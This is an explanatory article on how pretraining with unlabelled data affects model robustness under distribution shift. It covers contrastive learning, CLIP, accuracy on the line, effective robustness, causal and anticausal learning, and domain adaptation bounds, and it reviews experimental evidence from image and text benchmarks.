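# Pretraining on unlabelled data as a source of robustness, and the distribution shifts it may not cover

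## Pretraining, distribution shift and how robustness is measured

Pretraining means training a machine learning model on a very large dataset before adapting it to the task it will later perform. Adaptation then needs far fewer labelled examples, because the model has already learned useful features. Developers build most language models and many image classifiers this way, because labelling millions of examples for every new task is expensive and pretrained models are usually more accurate. They also count on pretraining for robustness, meaning that the model stays accurate when the inputs it receives in use differ from the labelled examples.

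### Learning without task labels

Unlabelled text easily supplies its own right answers for pretraining, since a model can be trained to predict any word in a passage from the words around it. Xiao and Zhu (2025), in *Foundations of Large Language Models*, call this self-supervised learning because the training signal comes from the data rather than from human annotators. GPT models predict each token (a word or a piece of one) from the tokens before it, while BERT, a language model from Google, uses the context on both sides. *Dive into Deep Learning* (2021) describes how BERT's training procedure picks 15% of the tokens at random and scores the model on how well it recovers them from the rest. To fill the gap in "the vet gave the … its rabies jab", a model needs some grammar and some knowledge of which animals go to the vet.

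Contrastive learning is a common way to pretrain on unlabelled images. It makes two altered copies of each photo, for instance by cropping it or changing its colours, and a network turns each copy into a list of numbers called an embedding. Training moves the embeddings of copies from the same photo closer together and pushes those from different photos apart.

CLIP, which OpenAI released in 2021, applies the same idea to images and their captions. Radford, Kim and colleagues (2021), in *Learning Transferable Visual Models From Natural Language Supervision*, collected 400 million image-text pairs from the internet. They searched for text containing any of 500,000 queries and took at most 20,000 pairs per query, which kept common subjects from dominating the data. CLIP has one network for images and one for text, and both produce embeddings in the same space. Each training step compares every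 image with every caption in a batch of 32,768 pairs. Training raises the cosine similarity (the cosine of the angle between two embeddings) of each image and its own caption, and lowers it for every other pairing in the batch. The team had first trained the model to predict the words of each caption, and found that learning was about four times as efficient when the model instead had to pick out the right caption as a whole.

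Here, "unlabelled" means without labels for the task the model will later perform. The data may have labels of other kinds. A caption such as "my cat asleep on the radiator" is a weak label, because it gives information about the photo but not a category from a fixed list. Radford and colleagues note that researchers have variously described closely related caption methods as unsupervised, self-supervised, weakly supervised and supervised. Much pretraining in computer vision uses ordinary category labels, above all those of ImageNet, whose standard training set holds 1.28 million photos in 1,000 classes. None of those labels marks a tissue slide as tumour or healthy, so ImageNet counts as unlabelled data for a model that will later make that distinction.

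### Adapting the model

Suppose a developer wants a classifier that tells cats from dogs. Full fine-tuning starts from the pretrained network and continues training all of its weights on labelled photos of cats and dogs. Linear probing leaves the network frozen and trains only a new final layer, which learns to weight the network's existing features. Zero-shot use requires no further training. With CLIP, the developer writes a short description of each class, such as "a photo of a cat", and the classifier picks the description whose embedding is closest to the photo's.

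The wording of those descriptions affects accuracy. A bare class name can be ambiguous (in ImageNet, "crane" can mean the bird or the construction machine), and captions on the web are rarely a single word. Radford and colleagues raised accuracy on ImageNet by 1.3 percentage points just by putting "a photo of a" before the class name. Their best model reached 76.2%, matching the original ResNet-50, a standard image network trained on all 1.28 million labelled ImageNet examples.

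Zero-shot use is possible without a text network. Miller, Taori and colleagues (2021), in *Accuracy on the Line*, tested classifiers trained on ImageNet on CIFAR-10, a set of small photos in ten classes, by restricting the possible answers to the matching ImageNet classes.

Of the three methods, full fine-tuning typically gives the best accuracy on data like the labelled set (Cohen-Wang, Vendrow and Mądry, 2024, *Ask Your Distribution Shift if Pre-Training is Right for You*). It also changes the pretrained features most freely, which can be a drawback when the data change.

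### Three distributions

Now suppose that the developer labelled only photos taken by day, and that people use the classifier at night. Three distributions are in play:

- The **pretraining distribution** is the source of the large dataset, perhaps images from all over the web.
- The **reference distribution** is the source of the labelled task data, here daytime photos of cats and dogs.
- The **shifted distribution** is what the model meets in deployment or in a robustness test, here photos taken at night.

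Much of the literature calls the second "in-distribution" and the third "out-of-distribution". Those names date from when models were trained on only one dataset, and Miller and colleagues remark that pretraining makes them less clear. A night photo, for example, lies outside the labelled data, but the model may have been pretrained on thousands like it from the web. The pretraining data's coverage of a shift is the degree to which they contain inputs like those of the shifted distribution. Coverage is separate from whether the shifted inputs could have come from the reference distribution.

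### Kinds of shift

The distribution P(x, y) over inputs x and labels y can be written as P(x) · P(y given x) or as P(y) · P(x given y). Shifts are usually named according to which of these factors changes. The definitions below follow Zhao (2026), *From Approximation to Emergence*; the examples are invented.

| Shift | What stays the same | What changes | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Covariate shift | P(y given x), the right label for each input | P(x), which inputs turn up | The classifier moves from day photos to night photos |
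| Label shift | P(x given y), what each class looks like | P(y), how common each class is | An animal shelter takes in far more cats in kitten season |
| Subpopulation shift | The rule for the task | The mix of groups | Hairless cats are rare in the labelled photos and common at one clinic |
| Concept shift | Nothing in particular | P(y given x) | A forum tightens its rules, and a comment that used to pass now counts as abuse |

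Unlabelled inputs alone cannot reveal a concept shift, since the inputs may look exactly as before while the right answers have changed. Covariate shift is more hopeful because the correct rule still holds, but the model may not have learned that rule for all inputs. For example, a network that has only seen cats in daylight may recognise them by colours that aren't visible at night. Zhao warns against naming a shift without checking that the part assumed to be stable really is. Real shifts also combine different types. At night, the classifier may well see both more cats and darker ones.

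### The test sets

Researchers measure robustness with pairs of test sets, one from the reference distribution and one from a shifted distribution with compatible classes. For image models the reference is very often ImageNet.

- **ImageNet-V2** is a new test set that its makers collected by following the original ImageNet procedure as closely as they could.
- **ImageNet-Sketch** consists of sketches of the ImageNet classes.
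- **ImageNet-R** consists of renditions, such as paintings, sculptures and cartoons, of a subset of those classes.
- **DomainNet** groups images of the same kinds of object by style, so that a model can learn from photographs and then face sketches and other stylised pictures.
- **WILDS** is a collection of ten datasets with shifts that arise in real applications.

WILDS covers a much wider range of data than the others. *Extending the WILDS Benchmark for Unsupervised Adaptation* (Sagawa, Koh and colleagues, 2021) describes a collection that includes satellite images, microscope slides, product reviews, molecules and computer code. In iWildCam, a model identifies the animals in photos from camera traps at new locations. In Camelyon17, it detects tumour tissue on slides from a hospital absent from its training data. In FMoW, it classifies land use in satellite images taken in later years than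 the training images.

### Accuracy on the line

One would expect models with the same reference accuracy to vary widely in accuracy on shifted data, and classical theory allows this. The standard bounds limit only the gap between a model's accuracies on the two distributions, and that limit is loose when the distributions differ a lot.

In *Measuring Robustness to Natural Distribution Shifts in Image Classification*, Taori, Dave and colleagues (2020) tested 204 ImageNet models under 213 conditions. Of these, 78 were standard models, trained on ImageNet with no special measure for robustness. All 78 were less accurate on ImageNet-V2, a new test set, than on ImageNet. The relationship between the two accuracies was almost exactly linear, so a model's ImageNet accuracy predicted how much it would lose. Humans do about equally well on both sets, so harder images or bad labels cannot easily account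 for the whole loss.

Miller and colleagues extended the result to other datasets with more than 3,000 trained models, and named it accuracy on the line. For 1,060 models trained on CIFAR-10, a straight line explained 99.7% of the variance in scores on a remake of its test set. For satellite images in FMoW, the figure was 98.4%. Old methods such as nearest neighbours lay on the same line as modern networks. Training for longer, or on a larger share of the same data, moved a model along the same line.

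The lines are straightest when the accuracies are rescaled. Accuracy cannot exceed 100%, so a straight trend in raw percentages must eventually bend. The probit transform removes this ceiling by replacing each accuracy with the point on a standard bell curve that has that share of the area to its left. An accuracy of 50% becomes 0, 84% becomes about 1 and 97.7% becomes about 2, so the step from 84% to 97.7% is as long as the step from 50% to 84%. This fits the experience that the last few errors are the hardest to remove. Some researchers instead use the logit, log(p / (1 − p)), which has a similar effect.

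### Effective robustness

The line makes it hard to show that a method improves robustness, because a better model will score higher on shifted data even if it is no more robust. Taori and colleagues give the example of one model whose accuracy falls from 80% to 75% under a shift and another whose accuracy falls from 90% to 76%. The second model scores higher on the shifted data, although its accuracy drops far more. The same problem arises with language models, and *Do Generalisation Results Generalise?* (2025) handles it by statistically removing the effect of reference accuracy before comparing results across test sets.

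Effective robustness is the standard correction. Write acc₁(f) for the reference accuracy of a model f and acc₂(f) for its shifted accuracy. Let β(x) be the shifted accuracy that the line predicts for a baseline model, trained from scratch without special measures, whose reference accuracy is x. Then

ρ(f) = acc₂(f) − β(acc₁(f)).

In an invented example, a pretrained cat-and-dog classifier labels 75% of daytime photos and 68% of night photos correctly. The line predicts 60% at night for models trained from scratch with the same daytime accuracy, so the pretrained classifier's effective robustness is 68 − 60 = 8 percentage points. Its accuracy still falls by 7 points at night, compared with a predicted fall of 15 points for the models trained from scratch.

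A model with a high ρ is not always the best choice. Another classifier that scores 90% by day and 80% at night, exactly as the line predicts, has zero effective robustness but is still the better choice at night. Taori and colleagues therefore also measure relative robustness, the shifted accuracy of a model with some treatment minus that of the same model without it. A treatment can do well on one measure and badly on the other. On a test built from neighbouring video frames, models trained to resist tiny changes to pixels had an average effective robustness of 6.7 points, but those built on ResNet-50 were on average 8.5 points less accurate on the shifted frames than the untreated network.

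*The Evolution of Out-of-Distribution Robustness Throughout Fine-Tuning* (Andreassen, Bahri and colleagues, 2021) reports that models well above the line, with more than one point of effective robustness, are exceedingly rare, and that zero-shot CLIP is the most notable exception.

### Where the line comes from, and where it fails

Miller and colleagues offer a small model of why a line should appear at all. Two classes form round Gaussian clouds in d dimensions, centred at μ and −μ, each with spread σ. A linear classifier has a direction θ, which we can take to have length 1, and labels each point by the side on which it falls. Its probit-scaled accuracy is then θ·μ / σ, the distance from a cloud's centre to the boundary in units of spread. The shift multiplies the centres by α and the spread by γ, and also moves the centres by an amount β in a random direction Δ (this β is just a number,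 unrelated to the baseline function above). The new probit-scaled accuracy is

(α/γ) · (old value) + (β/γσ) · (θ·Δ).

The first term is a straight line with slope α/γ. The second is nearly zero when d is large, because a random direction in a high-dimensional space is almost perpendicular to any direction fixed beforehand. With α = 0.7 and γ = 1, any classifier at 84% drops to about 76%, and any at 97.7% drops to about 92%, regardless of how its θ was obtained. Real images are not round clouds, so the model shows only how a line can arise. One test does support its prediction that the line should break when the shift alters the shape of the clouds as well as their size. With plain Gaussian noise added to CIFAR-10 images, R² was only 0.44; with noise that had the same covariance as the images, it was 0.93.

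Some natural shifts also show no linear relationship between reference accuracy and accuracy under shift. On Camelyon17, models with 95% reference accuracy scored anywhere from about 50%, the level of random guessing, to 95% on slides from the new hospital. A gain of a few points over a baseline fitted to such scattered results would mean little, so Cohen-Wang and colleagues restrict their measurements to shifts where a line fits well.

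A strong correlation between reference and shifted accuracy can also hide subsets of the shifted data on which models with higher reference accuracy do worse. Salaudeen, Zhang and colleagues (2025) searched for such subsets in *Aggregation Hides Out-of-Distribution Generalization Failures from Spurious Correlations*. In a chest X-ray benchmark, the correlation was 0.86 over the full shifted set but −0.60 over a subset of 55,000 images, about three quarters of the whole. The search selects images to produce this result, so finding some subset proves little. But the size of this one is harder to dismiss, and the researchers checked their selections on models not used in the search. In another benchmark, with sketches as the shifted set, only a small fraction of the images showed this pattern.

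The suspected cause is spurious correlation, where a feature predicts the label in the training data but not in general. Sanyal, Hu and colleagues (2024), in *Accuracy on the wrong line*, show that noisy labels together with irrelevant features can be enough to make the correlation between in-distribution and out-of-distribution accuracy negative. *Are Domain Generalization Benchmarks with Accuracy on the Line Misspecified?* argues that popular benchmarks show a strong positive correlation because they leave out the shifts in which such features do harm. If that is right, average effective robustness on those benchmarks is weak evidence of how well a model will perform when a spurious feature stops predicting the label.

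The Gaussian model also suggests how pretraining might affect robustness. Its argument assumes that θ is independent of Δ, the direction of the shift. An adversary who knows θ can break this assumption by choosing the Δ that does the most damage. Pretraining data that carry information about Δ can also break it, by helping training find a θ that suits the shifted data, which would put the model above the line. In experiments by Miller and colleagues, pretraining on ImageNet put models on a different line for the camera-trap photos of iWildCam. For the satellite images of FMoW, it made models more accurate on both test sets but left them on the same line as models without pretraining.

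## Why unlabelled data could help where labels are missing

A developer who has labelled only daytime photos of cats and dogs may still expect a pretrained classifier to cope at night. That expectation rests on four premises:

1. The pretraining data contain inputs like those of the shifted distribution. Here, the web images include cats and dogs at night.
2. The structure of those inputs links them to the labelled ones, so that a rule learned on one extends to the other. Night photos of cats have enough in common with day photos of cats for the model to relate them without labels.
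3. Adaptation keeps what pretraining learned. Fine-tuning on day photos leaves the features that work at night in place.
4. The labels single out the intended rule on the new inputs. If every labelled cat sits on a sofa, "animal on a sofa" fits the labels as well as "cat" does, and the two rules disagree about a dog on a sofa at night.

The argument fails if any of these premises is false, and later sections test each one against experiments. The use of unlabelled data to defend against attackers has its own theory, which also comes later. The link between unlabelled and labelled inputs needs the most explaining, because the night photos have no labels and it isn't obvious what a model could learn from them about telling cats from dogs.

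### From inputs to labels

Unlabelled photos are samples from P(x), while the task requires P(y given x). Probability theory alone doesn't link the two, since any collection of photos is compatible with any labelling rule, including one that swaps the labels "cat" and "dog" for photos taken at night. Unlabelled data therefore help only with an assumption about how the labels relate to the distribution of inputs, as Rigollet (2007) explains in *Generalization error bounds in semi-supervised classification under the cluster assumption*.

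The best-known example is the cluster assumption, that inputs in the same cluster have the same label. Suppose that 10,000 photos, each reduced to two numbers, form two dense clusters. The developer has labels for six of them, four cats in one cluster and two dogs in the other. Under the cluster assumption, those six labels determine the labels of all 10,000 photos. Without the unlabelled photos, the developer would have to guess the boundary between cats and dogs from six scattered points. A closely related assumption, low-density separation, is that the boundary lies where there are few inputs.

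Finding the clusters takes data too. *Generalization Bounds For Unsupervised and Semi-Supervised Learning With Autoencoders* (2019) restates a theorem by Singh and colleagues on when unlabelled data are as good as knowing the clusters in advance. With m unlabelled points in N dimensions, it is enough, under suitable conditions, for the gap between clusters to exceed

C₀ · ((log m)² / m)^(1/N),

where C₀ is a constant. With a million points, the required gap is about 0.014 · C₀ in two dimensions but 0.92 · C₀ in a hundred. A photo has thousands of pixels, so this is little comfort unless photos really vary in far fewer ways than that.

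Even perfectly clear clusters can fail to match the labels. Photos of cats and dogs might form an indoor cluster and an outdoor cluster, each with as many cats as dogs. Von Kügelgen, Mey and colleagues (2019) constructed a dataset like this in *Semi-supervised learning, causality, and the conditional cluster assumption*. Standard clustering methods would separate its two clusters but still get about half the labels wrong.

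Unlabelled data can't help in regions where there is none, a point that Mey and Loog (2019), in their survey *Improvability Through Semi-Supervised Learning*, attribute to Rigollet. The unlabelled data must therefore cover the regions where labels are missing. But coverage isn't sufficient under the cluster assumption, because night photos of cats may well form their own cluster with no labelled photo in it.

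### When the label causes the input

Whether P(x) carries information about the labels may depend on whether the inputs cause the labels or the labels cause the inputs. Schölkopf, Janzing and colleagues (2012), in *On Causal and Anticausal Learning*, assume that knowing the distribution of a cause reveals nothing about the mechanism that turns it into an effect, and vice versa. They conclude that unlabelled data can help a model predict a cause from its effect (anticausal learning), but not an effect from its cause (causal learning).

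Recognising handwritten digits is an example of anticausal learning, because a person's decision to write a 7 produces the image. The images are therefore a mixture of ten kinds, one for each digit, and some of that structure is visible even without labels. In gene splicing, where a cell cuts and rejoins the RNA copy of a gene, the input sequence instead helps produce the outcome to be predicted. The splicing machinery works in much the same way whatever sequences it receives, so a million more sequences with unknown outcomes would not reveal how it works.

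The asymmetry can be seen in a mechanism that squares its input, with causes spread evenly between 0 and 1. Half of the causes are below 0.5, so half of the effects are below 0.25. The effects bunch up near zero, where the curve is flat. Someone who sees only the effects, and assumes the causes are evenly spread, can work out that each cause is the square root of its effect. Seeing only the causes doesn't reveal the mechanism, because they would be evenly spread whatever it did.

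Schölkopf and colleagues checked the prediction against published results. Among 31 regression datasets, they judged seven to be anticausal and nine causal. Unlabelled data reduced the error on all seven anticausal datasets (p = 0.016, the lowest value possible in a two-sided test of this kind with seven datasets) and usually made little difference on the causal ones (p = 0.65). There was less evidence from classification, with only four causal datasets, and they relied on judgement to sort both the regression and classification datasets.

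In *Causal Direction of Data Collection Matters*, Jin, von Kügelgen and colleagues (2021) collected many more results, all from language tasks. Unlabelled data added 0.04 points on average across 55 causal cases and 1.70 points across 50 anticausal ones. The causal cases had a standard deviation of 4.23 points, so their near-zero average hides some large gains and losses. Publication bias may also have skewed the sample.

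They also ran a controlled experiment with a cipher that replaces each letter with the one 13 places later in the alphabet. They added noise to either the English or the cipher text, which made the noisy side the effect. In the anticausal direction, where a model had to recover the clean side from the noisy one, unlabelled text raised its BLEU score (a measure of overlap with the correct text, out of 100) by 38 points. In the causal direction, it raised scores by only 2 and 4 points. The anticausal models started lower, at about 8 points against 17 to 19, but finished more than 20 points ahead. Part of that lead may come from the task itself, since the causal models had to predict the noisy text and no model can predict random noise.

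The same task can be causal in one dataset and anticausal in another. For SQuAD, a question-answering dataset, annotators started from a piece of text and wrote a question that it answered. The answer came first, so predicting it from the question is anticausal. Natural Questions started from real search queries and the answers came later, so the task is causal.

In the causal direction, the right label for a given input should stay the same when the mix of inputs changes, but unlabelled data contain no information about that label. Unlabelled data are informative in the anticausal direction, but there P(y given x) depends on how common each class is. For example, a blurry photo from an animal shelter is more likely to show a cat in kitten season, when cats are more common. Jin and colleagues found a matching pattern when models could adapt to a new domain with a few labelled examples from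 it. The average gain was 5.18 points on causal tasks and 1.26 on anticausal ones.

Photo classification is hard to place in this scheme. *Invariant Risk Minimization* (2019) ends with a dialogue in which a student objects that most image classification is causal, because annotators produce the labels by looking at the pixels. If so, unlabelled photos should not help a model tell cats from dogs. The other student agrees about such tasks but notes that some labels originate differently, such as a biopsy result paired with an X-ray.

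For photos of cats and dogs, the weak point of the objection is the independence assumption. The animal caused the photo, and annotators learned the words "cat" and "dog" in a world that already contained both animals, so their labelling habits and the distribution of photos have a common origin. Von Kügelgen and colleagues accept that some mechanisms may be dependent because they evolved together, and Schölkopf and colleagues put datasets that have an unobserved common cause in the same group as anticausal ones. The objection is stronger where people set the categories by convention, as with a forum's rules on which comments count as abuse.

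Many tasks also involve predicting from both causes and effects. A doctor predicts disease from risk factors, which are causes, and symptoms, which are effects. Von Kügelgen and colleagues show that the useful information in unlabelled records is then in how symptoms vary among people with the same risk factors. If smokers of the same age fall into two groups by their test results, one group may well be ill. A method built on this idea was the only one they tried that beat a purely supervised baseline on all five of their datasets, two of them medical.

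Unlabelled data can sometimes help even when the inputs are causes of the label. It shows which inputs are common, so a model too simple to be accurate everywhere can be made accurate on those. But it gives no information about the mechanism by which the causes produce the label, and *On the Role of Priors in Bayesian Causal Learning* (2025) reports that it may even slow down learning that mechanism.

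### The term that unlabelled data cannot estimate

The theory so far mostly concerns labelled and unlabelled data from the same distribution. For a shift, the standard result is a bound by Ben-David, Blitzer and colleagues (2009), in *A theory of learning from different domains*. Let H be the family of classifiers from which the developer chooses, such as all linear classifiers on some set of features. Then for every classifier h in H,

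error(h, shifted) ≤ error(h, reference) + ½ d + λ.

The developer can estimate the reference error from labelled reference data, here the day photos.

The divergence d compares the distributions of daytime and nighttime inputs. Any two classifiers in H disagree on some fraction of the inputs by day and some fraction at night. The largest difference between those two fractions, over all pairs of classifiers in H, is ½ d. If d is small, a classifier that mostly agrees with a good rule by day must also mostly agree with it at night.

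The developer can estimate d from unlabelled data by marking every day photo 0 and every night photo 1, and training a model to tell them apart. Strictly, the model must come from the family of all disagreements between pairs of classifiers in H. Half of d is then 1 minus the sum of the best such model's error rates on the two kinds of photo. If that model is wrong on 46% of each kind, half of d is 0.08.

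With finite samples, the bound has an extra term that shrinks as the amount of unlabelled data grows. For a simple family of classifiers with a VC dimension (a measure of their flexibility) of 10, a million unlabelled inputs from each distribution reduce this term to about 0.07. Deep networks have VC dimensions in the millions or more, so the term is far greater than 1 at that sample size. The bound therefore guarantees nothing for deep networks, though it is still a useful way to think about the problem.

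The last term, λ, is the lowest total error that any single classifier in H can achieve, adding its error on the reference distribution to its error on the shifted one. If the reference error is 5%, ½ d is 0.08 and λ is 0.04, the shifted error is at most 17%, ignoring sampling error. However, calculating λ requires labels from the shifted distribution, which here are the night labels.

Suppose, as an extreme case, that the classifier uses only ear shape, and ear shapes have the same distribution by day and at night. Then d is zero. If pointed ears mean "cat" at both times, λ can be zero as well. If they mean "cat" by day and "dog" at night, every classifier's day and night error rates add up to 1, so λ is 1 and the bound is useless. The unlabelled photos are identical in both cases. The bound therefore assumes the link between labelled and unlabelled inputs that the argument for pretraining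 needs.

The bound inspired a popular way of using unlabelled data, which is to learn features that make the two distributions look alike. Domain-adversarial networks train the features to be useful for classifying the labelled inputs but not for identifying which distribution an input came from, which a second network is trained to predict. However, the distributions can also be made to look alike by matching daytime cats with night-time dogs, which reduces d but increases λ.

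Contrastive pretraining seems to carry a rule across distributions by some means other than making their features similar. In *Connect, Not Collapse*, Shen, Jones and colleagues (2022) pretrained models on unlabelled images from both distributions, then fine-tuned them on labelled reference images. On DomainNet, they could identify an image's domain from its pretrained features with an error of 8%, compared with 14% for domain-adversarial features. An error of 8% on each domain would put ½ d at about 0.84, so the bound would allow almost any failure. Yet the pretrained models averaged 44.9% accuracy on the shifted domains, close to the 45.8% of domain-adversarial training with the same augmentations. On Entity-30, a benchmark made from ImageNet, the pretrained models did better, with 62.0% against 57.5%.

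### How augmentations connect day and night

Shen and colleagues attribute the effect to the altered copies of photos that contrastive learning trains on. A tight crop may leave only a patch of fur that could belong to a cat or a dog. Changing a photo's colours can make it resemble a photo from another domain. Such copies connect different kinds of photos, and training places kinds closer together when they are more strongly connected.

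Their smallest example has four images: a sketch and a photo of a clock, and a sketch and a photo of a butterfly. It works equally well with cats and dogs by day and at night. Take two altered copies of one original, and suppose that the first looks like a day cat. The second may resemble any of the four groups:

- a day cat, with probability ρ;
- a night cat, with probability α (only the lighting differs);
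- a day dog, with probability β (only the animal differs);
- a night dog, with probability γ (both differ).

The same four probabilities apply when starting from any of the other groups. In the version of contrastive learning that the theory covers, the model learns the strongest patterns in these connections, which are the leading eigenvectors of the table of probabilities. Each pattern assigns every group a plus or a minus. Its strength, the eigenvalue, is the probability that a connection joins groups with the same sign minus the probability that it joins groups with opposite signs.

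In one invented case, ρ = 0.60, α = 0.20, β = 0.15 and γ = 0.05, so a copy rarely changes both animal and lighting. In a second invented case, ρ is still 0.60, but α = 0.05, β = 0.25 and γ = 0.10. The second case might arise if the day cats and night dogs sat on sofas while the day dogs and night cats were on lawns, because background crops would then connect the wrong animals.

| Pattern | Day cat | Day dog | Night cat | Night dog | Strength | First case | Sofas and lawns |
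|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Animal | + | − | + | − | ρ + α − β − γ | 0.60 | 0.30 |
| Lighting | + | + | − | − | ρ + β − α − γ | 0.50 | 0.70 |
| Mixed | + | − | − | + | ρ + γ − α − β | 0.30 | 0.40 |

If the model has three features, one is the same for every photo, because the pattern with a plus everywhere always has the greatest strength, 1. That leaves two features for patterns in the table.

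In the first case, the model keeps the animal and lighting features. Each feature's size is the square root of its pattern's strength, so a cat photographed by day has values of +0.77 for animal and +0.71 for lighting, and a cat photographed at night has +0.77 and −0.71. Only the animal feature varies among day photos, so a linear classifier trained on them learns to use that feature alone. It then classifies every night photo correctly, even though the features separate day from night perfectly.

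When the photos include sofas and lawns, the animal pattern is the weakest, so the model discards it and keeps only the lighting pattern and the mixed pattern. In day photos, the mixed pattern is positive for cats and negative for dogs, so a classifier trained on them is 100% accurate by day. At night the signs are reversed, and the classifier gets every photo wrong. The developer could not detect this problem from the labelled data, which contains only day photos.

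Shen and colleagues prove a more general result for any number of classes, in a random graph whose connections follow the same four probabilities. If ρ is greater than both α and β, and both are greater than γ, the error on the shifted domain is likely to approach zero as the number of images in each group grows.

Transfer needs less than this. *Beyond Separability* (HaoChen, Wei and colleagues, 2022) drops the condition on β and the symmetry of the graph, and requires only that each night group connect more strongly to day photos of its own animal than to those of the other. In the simplest case, if the model could keep every pattern, a classifier that compared a night cat with the average day cat and the average day dog would give it a score proportional to α − γ. A positive score labels it a cat, and a negative score labels it a dog. The difference α − γ is 0.15 in the first case and −0.05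 with sofas and lawns.

Real models have too few features to keep every pattern, so the full proof follows chains of connections. Each chain starts at a night cat and hops from photo to photo, and the proof compares its chances of reaching a day cat and a day dog. Longer chains suppress the weak patterns that a limited set of features reproduces badly, but chains that are too long lose the difference between those chances. With the numbers of the first case, the advantage of day cats over day dogs is 15 percentage points after one hop and about 0.3 after ten. The theorem therefore requires connections between matching groups to be much stronger than those between mismatched groups (eight times as strong is enough) and not too weak compared with all the connections that leave a group.

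The same features can therefore support two tasks. A classifier can learn to tell cats from dogs by day and apply the rule at night, or learn to tell day from night using cats and apply the rule to dogs. Earlier theory of how labels spread between domains required more connections between examples of the same class in different domains than between examples of different classes in the same domain. This condition cannot hold for both tasks at once.

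### Do real images have such connections?

Shen and colleagues estimated the connections by training classifiers to tell apart altered images from two groups, reasoning that more errors meant a stronger connection. In DomainNet, the average error was 27.4% for the same class in different domains and 25.1% when both class and domain differed. The first error is higher, as the theory requires, but only slightly. The gap was much wider in Living-17, another ImageNet-based benchmark, at 36.6% against 19.6%. When they fine-tuned CLIP to tell the groups apart instead, the DomainNet errors fell to 4.6% and 0.5%, a far larger ratio.

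Ratios of these estimates explained 78% of the variance in accuracy under shift across 12 pairs of DomainNet domains, after an adjustment for the difficulty of each target domain. A formula with two fitted parameters can fit 12 data points well by chance, but this one also explained 79% and 60% of the variance for two other contrastive methods. It explained only 21% on average for methods without contrastive pretraining, as one would expect if the connections matter specifically to contrastive learning.

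An experiment on the pretraining data gives stronger evidence because it directly changed the connections between domains. The researchers kept only the Living-17 images whose domain was easiest to identify, which removed those most likely to bridge the two domains. Accuracy on the shifted data was 4 to 16 points lower after pretraining on these images than after pretraining on random subsets. The subsets were the same size, so the drop must come from which images were removed.

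Even with good connections, accuracy under shift depends a lot on how the developer uses the labels. HaoChen and colleagues compared several linear classifiers on one set of pretrained features. On Living-17, ordinary linear probing reached 54.7% accuracy on the shifted classes. Classifying each image by comparing it with the average features of each labelled class raised accuracy to 67.4%, and giving more weight to the directions in which the unlabelled data vary most raised it to 72.0%. The class-average method was less accurate than linear probing on the reference data, so a developer who chose by reference accuracy would have picked the worse classifier for the shift.

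Garg, Balakrishnan and colleagues (2023), in *Complementary Benefits of Contrastive Learning and Self-Training Under Distribution Shift*, found a similar gap between how well a classifier could do on shifted data using pretrained features and how well one trained on reference labels does. Across eight benchmarks, contrastive pretraining on reference and shifted inputs raised average accuracy on shifted data from 48.9% to 62.4%. They explain the gap with a toy model in which each input has one reliable feature and one spurious one. Pretraining amplifies the reliable feature but doesn't fully remove the spurious one. Because the spurious feature fits the reference labels perfectly, a classifier trained on those labels still relies on it to some extent. Cohen-Wang and colleagues prove a related limit for logistic regression.

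Garg and colleagues reduced this reliance by using the unlabelled shifted inputs a second time, for self-training. In this method, the classifier predicts labels for the inputs and then trains on those predictions. In the toy model, the spurious feature no longer correlates with the label in the shifted data, so the classifier gradually stops using it if its first predictions are good enough. Adding self-training to contrastive pretraining raised average accuracy on the eight benchmarks to 67.6%, compared with 57.0% for self-training alone.

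## The evidence that broad pretraining improves robustness

In 2018, it was unclear whether image models needed pretraining. Kaiming He and colleagues had shown that object detectors trained from scratch could match pretrained ones if they trained for long enough, even with a tenth of the usual labelled data. Most of the experiments below date from the next five years. Developers have since replaced nearly all of the models, so the scores are out of date, but the comparisons are still informative because the researchers often chose each model's training data.

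### Wrong labels and rare classes

Hendrycks, Lee and Mazeika (2019), in *Using Pre-Training Can Improve Model Robustness and Uncertainty*, replied that pretraining helps most when something is wrong with the labelled data. They pretrained a network on ImageNet photos shrunk to 32 × 32 pixels, fine-tuned it on CIFAR-10, and compared it with a network trained on CIFAR-10 from scratch. The pretraining used ImageNet's category labels, some of which cover the same animals and vehicles as CIFAR-10's, so they also tried removing 153 related classes from the pretraining data.

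In one test, a share of the training labels was replaced with random ones, from none to all in steps of 10%, and the error was averaged over that range. On CIFAR-10, pretraining cut the average error from 28.7% to 15.9%. When the related classes were removed from the pretraining data, the error was 14.5%, so the benefit didn't depend on having seen labelled cats and trucks beforehand. On CIFAR-100, pretraining cut the average error from 55.4% to 39.1%.

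Part of the explanation is that the pretrained network needed only ten passes over the data. The network trained from scratch made 100, and such networks start to memorise wrong labels late in training.

Another test made some classes rare, with 5,000 training images in the largest class and 250 in the smallest, while the test set stayed balanced. As the imbalance increased, the error of networks trained from scratch rose from 15.8% to 23.7%, while that of pretrained networks rose only from 7.2% to 8.0%. The best of three methods designed for imbalanced data still had an error of 19.7% at the greatest imbalance. Removing the related classes from pretraining raised the error by about two percentage points.

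Pretraining also made low confidence a better sign that an input is unfamiliar. The usual measure is AUROC, the probability that a classifier is less confident on an unfamiliar image than on a familiar one. Pretraining raised AUROC from 69.4% to 83.1% for CIFAR-100 classifiers, but only from 71.8% to 73.9% for Tiny ImageNet classifiers, whose pretraining data excluded Tiny ImageNet's 200 classes.

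### Text from an unfamiliar source

In *Pretrained Transformers Improve Out-of-Distribution Robustness*, Hendrycks, Liu and colleagues (2020) changed what the inputs looked like, which none of those robustness tests did. Using seven text datasets, they trained each model on text from one source and tested it on text from another, with no adaptation in between. They compared Transformers (the type of network behind BERT and GPT) with older designs such as LSTMs, which read a text word by word, and convolutional networks.

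The table gives accuracy for models trained on IMDb to classify film reviews as positive or negative, then tested on SST-2. IMDb has long reviews by amateurs, and SST-2 has short extracts from reviews by professional critics.

| Model | IMDb (reference) | SST-2 (shifted) |
|---|---|---|
| LSTM with word2vec | 89.9% | 63.7% |
| Convolutional network with word2vec | 91.0% | 83.0% |
| BERT Base | 91.8% | 87.6% |
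| BERT Large | 92.9% | 88.6% |
| RoBERTa | 94.3% | 91.0% |

The convolutional network and BERT Base were less than a point apart on IMDb but almost five points apart on SST-2, so better accuracy on IMDb can't account for the whole difference. The contrast was greater when models rated how similar two sentences were. An LSTM trained on image captions had a correlation with human ratings of 0.76 on image captions but only 0.38 on video captions, while RoBERTa stayed at 0.94. When the shift was mild, as between reviews of American and Chinese restaurants, the convolutional network lost no more accuracy than RoBERTa. When the shift was extreme, BERT also did poorly, as when it was trained on reviews of baby clothes and tested on reviews of music.

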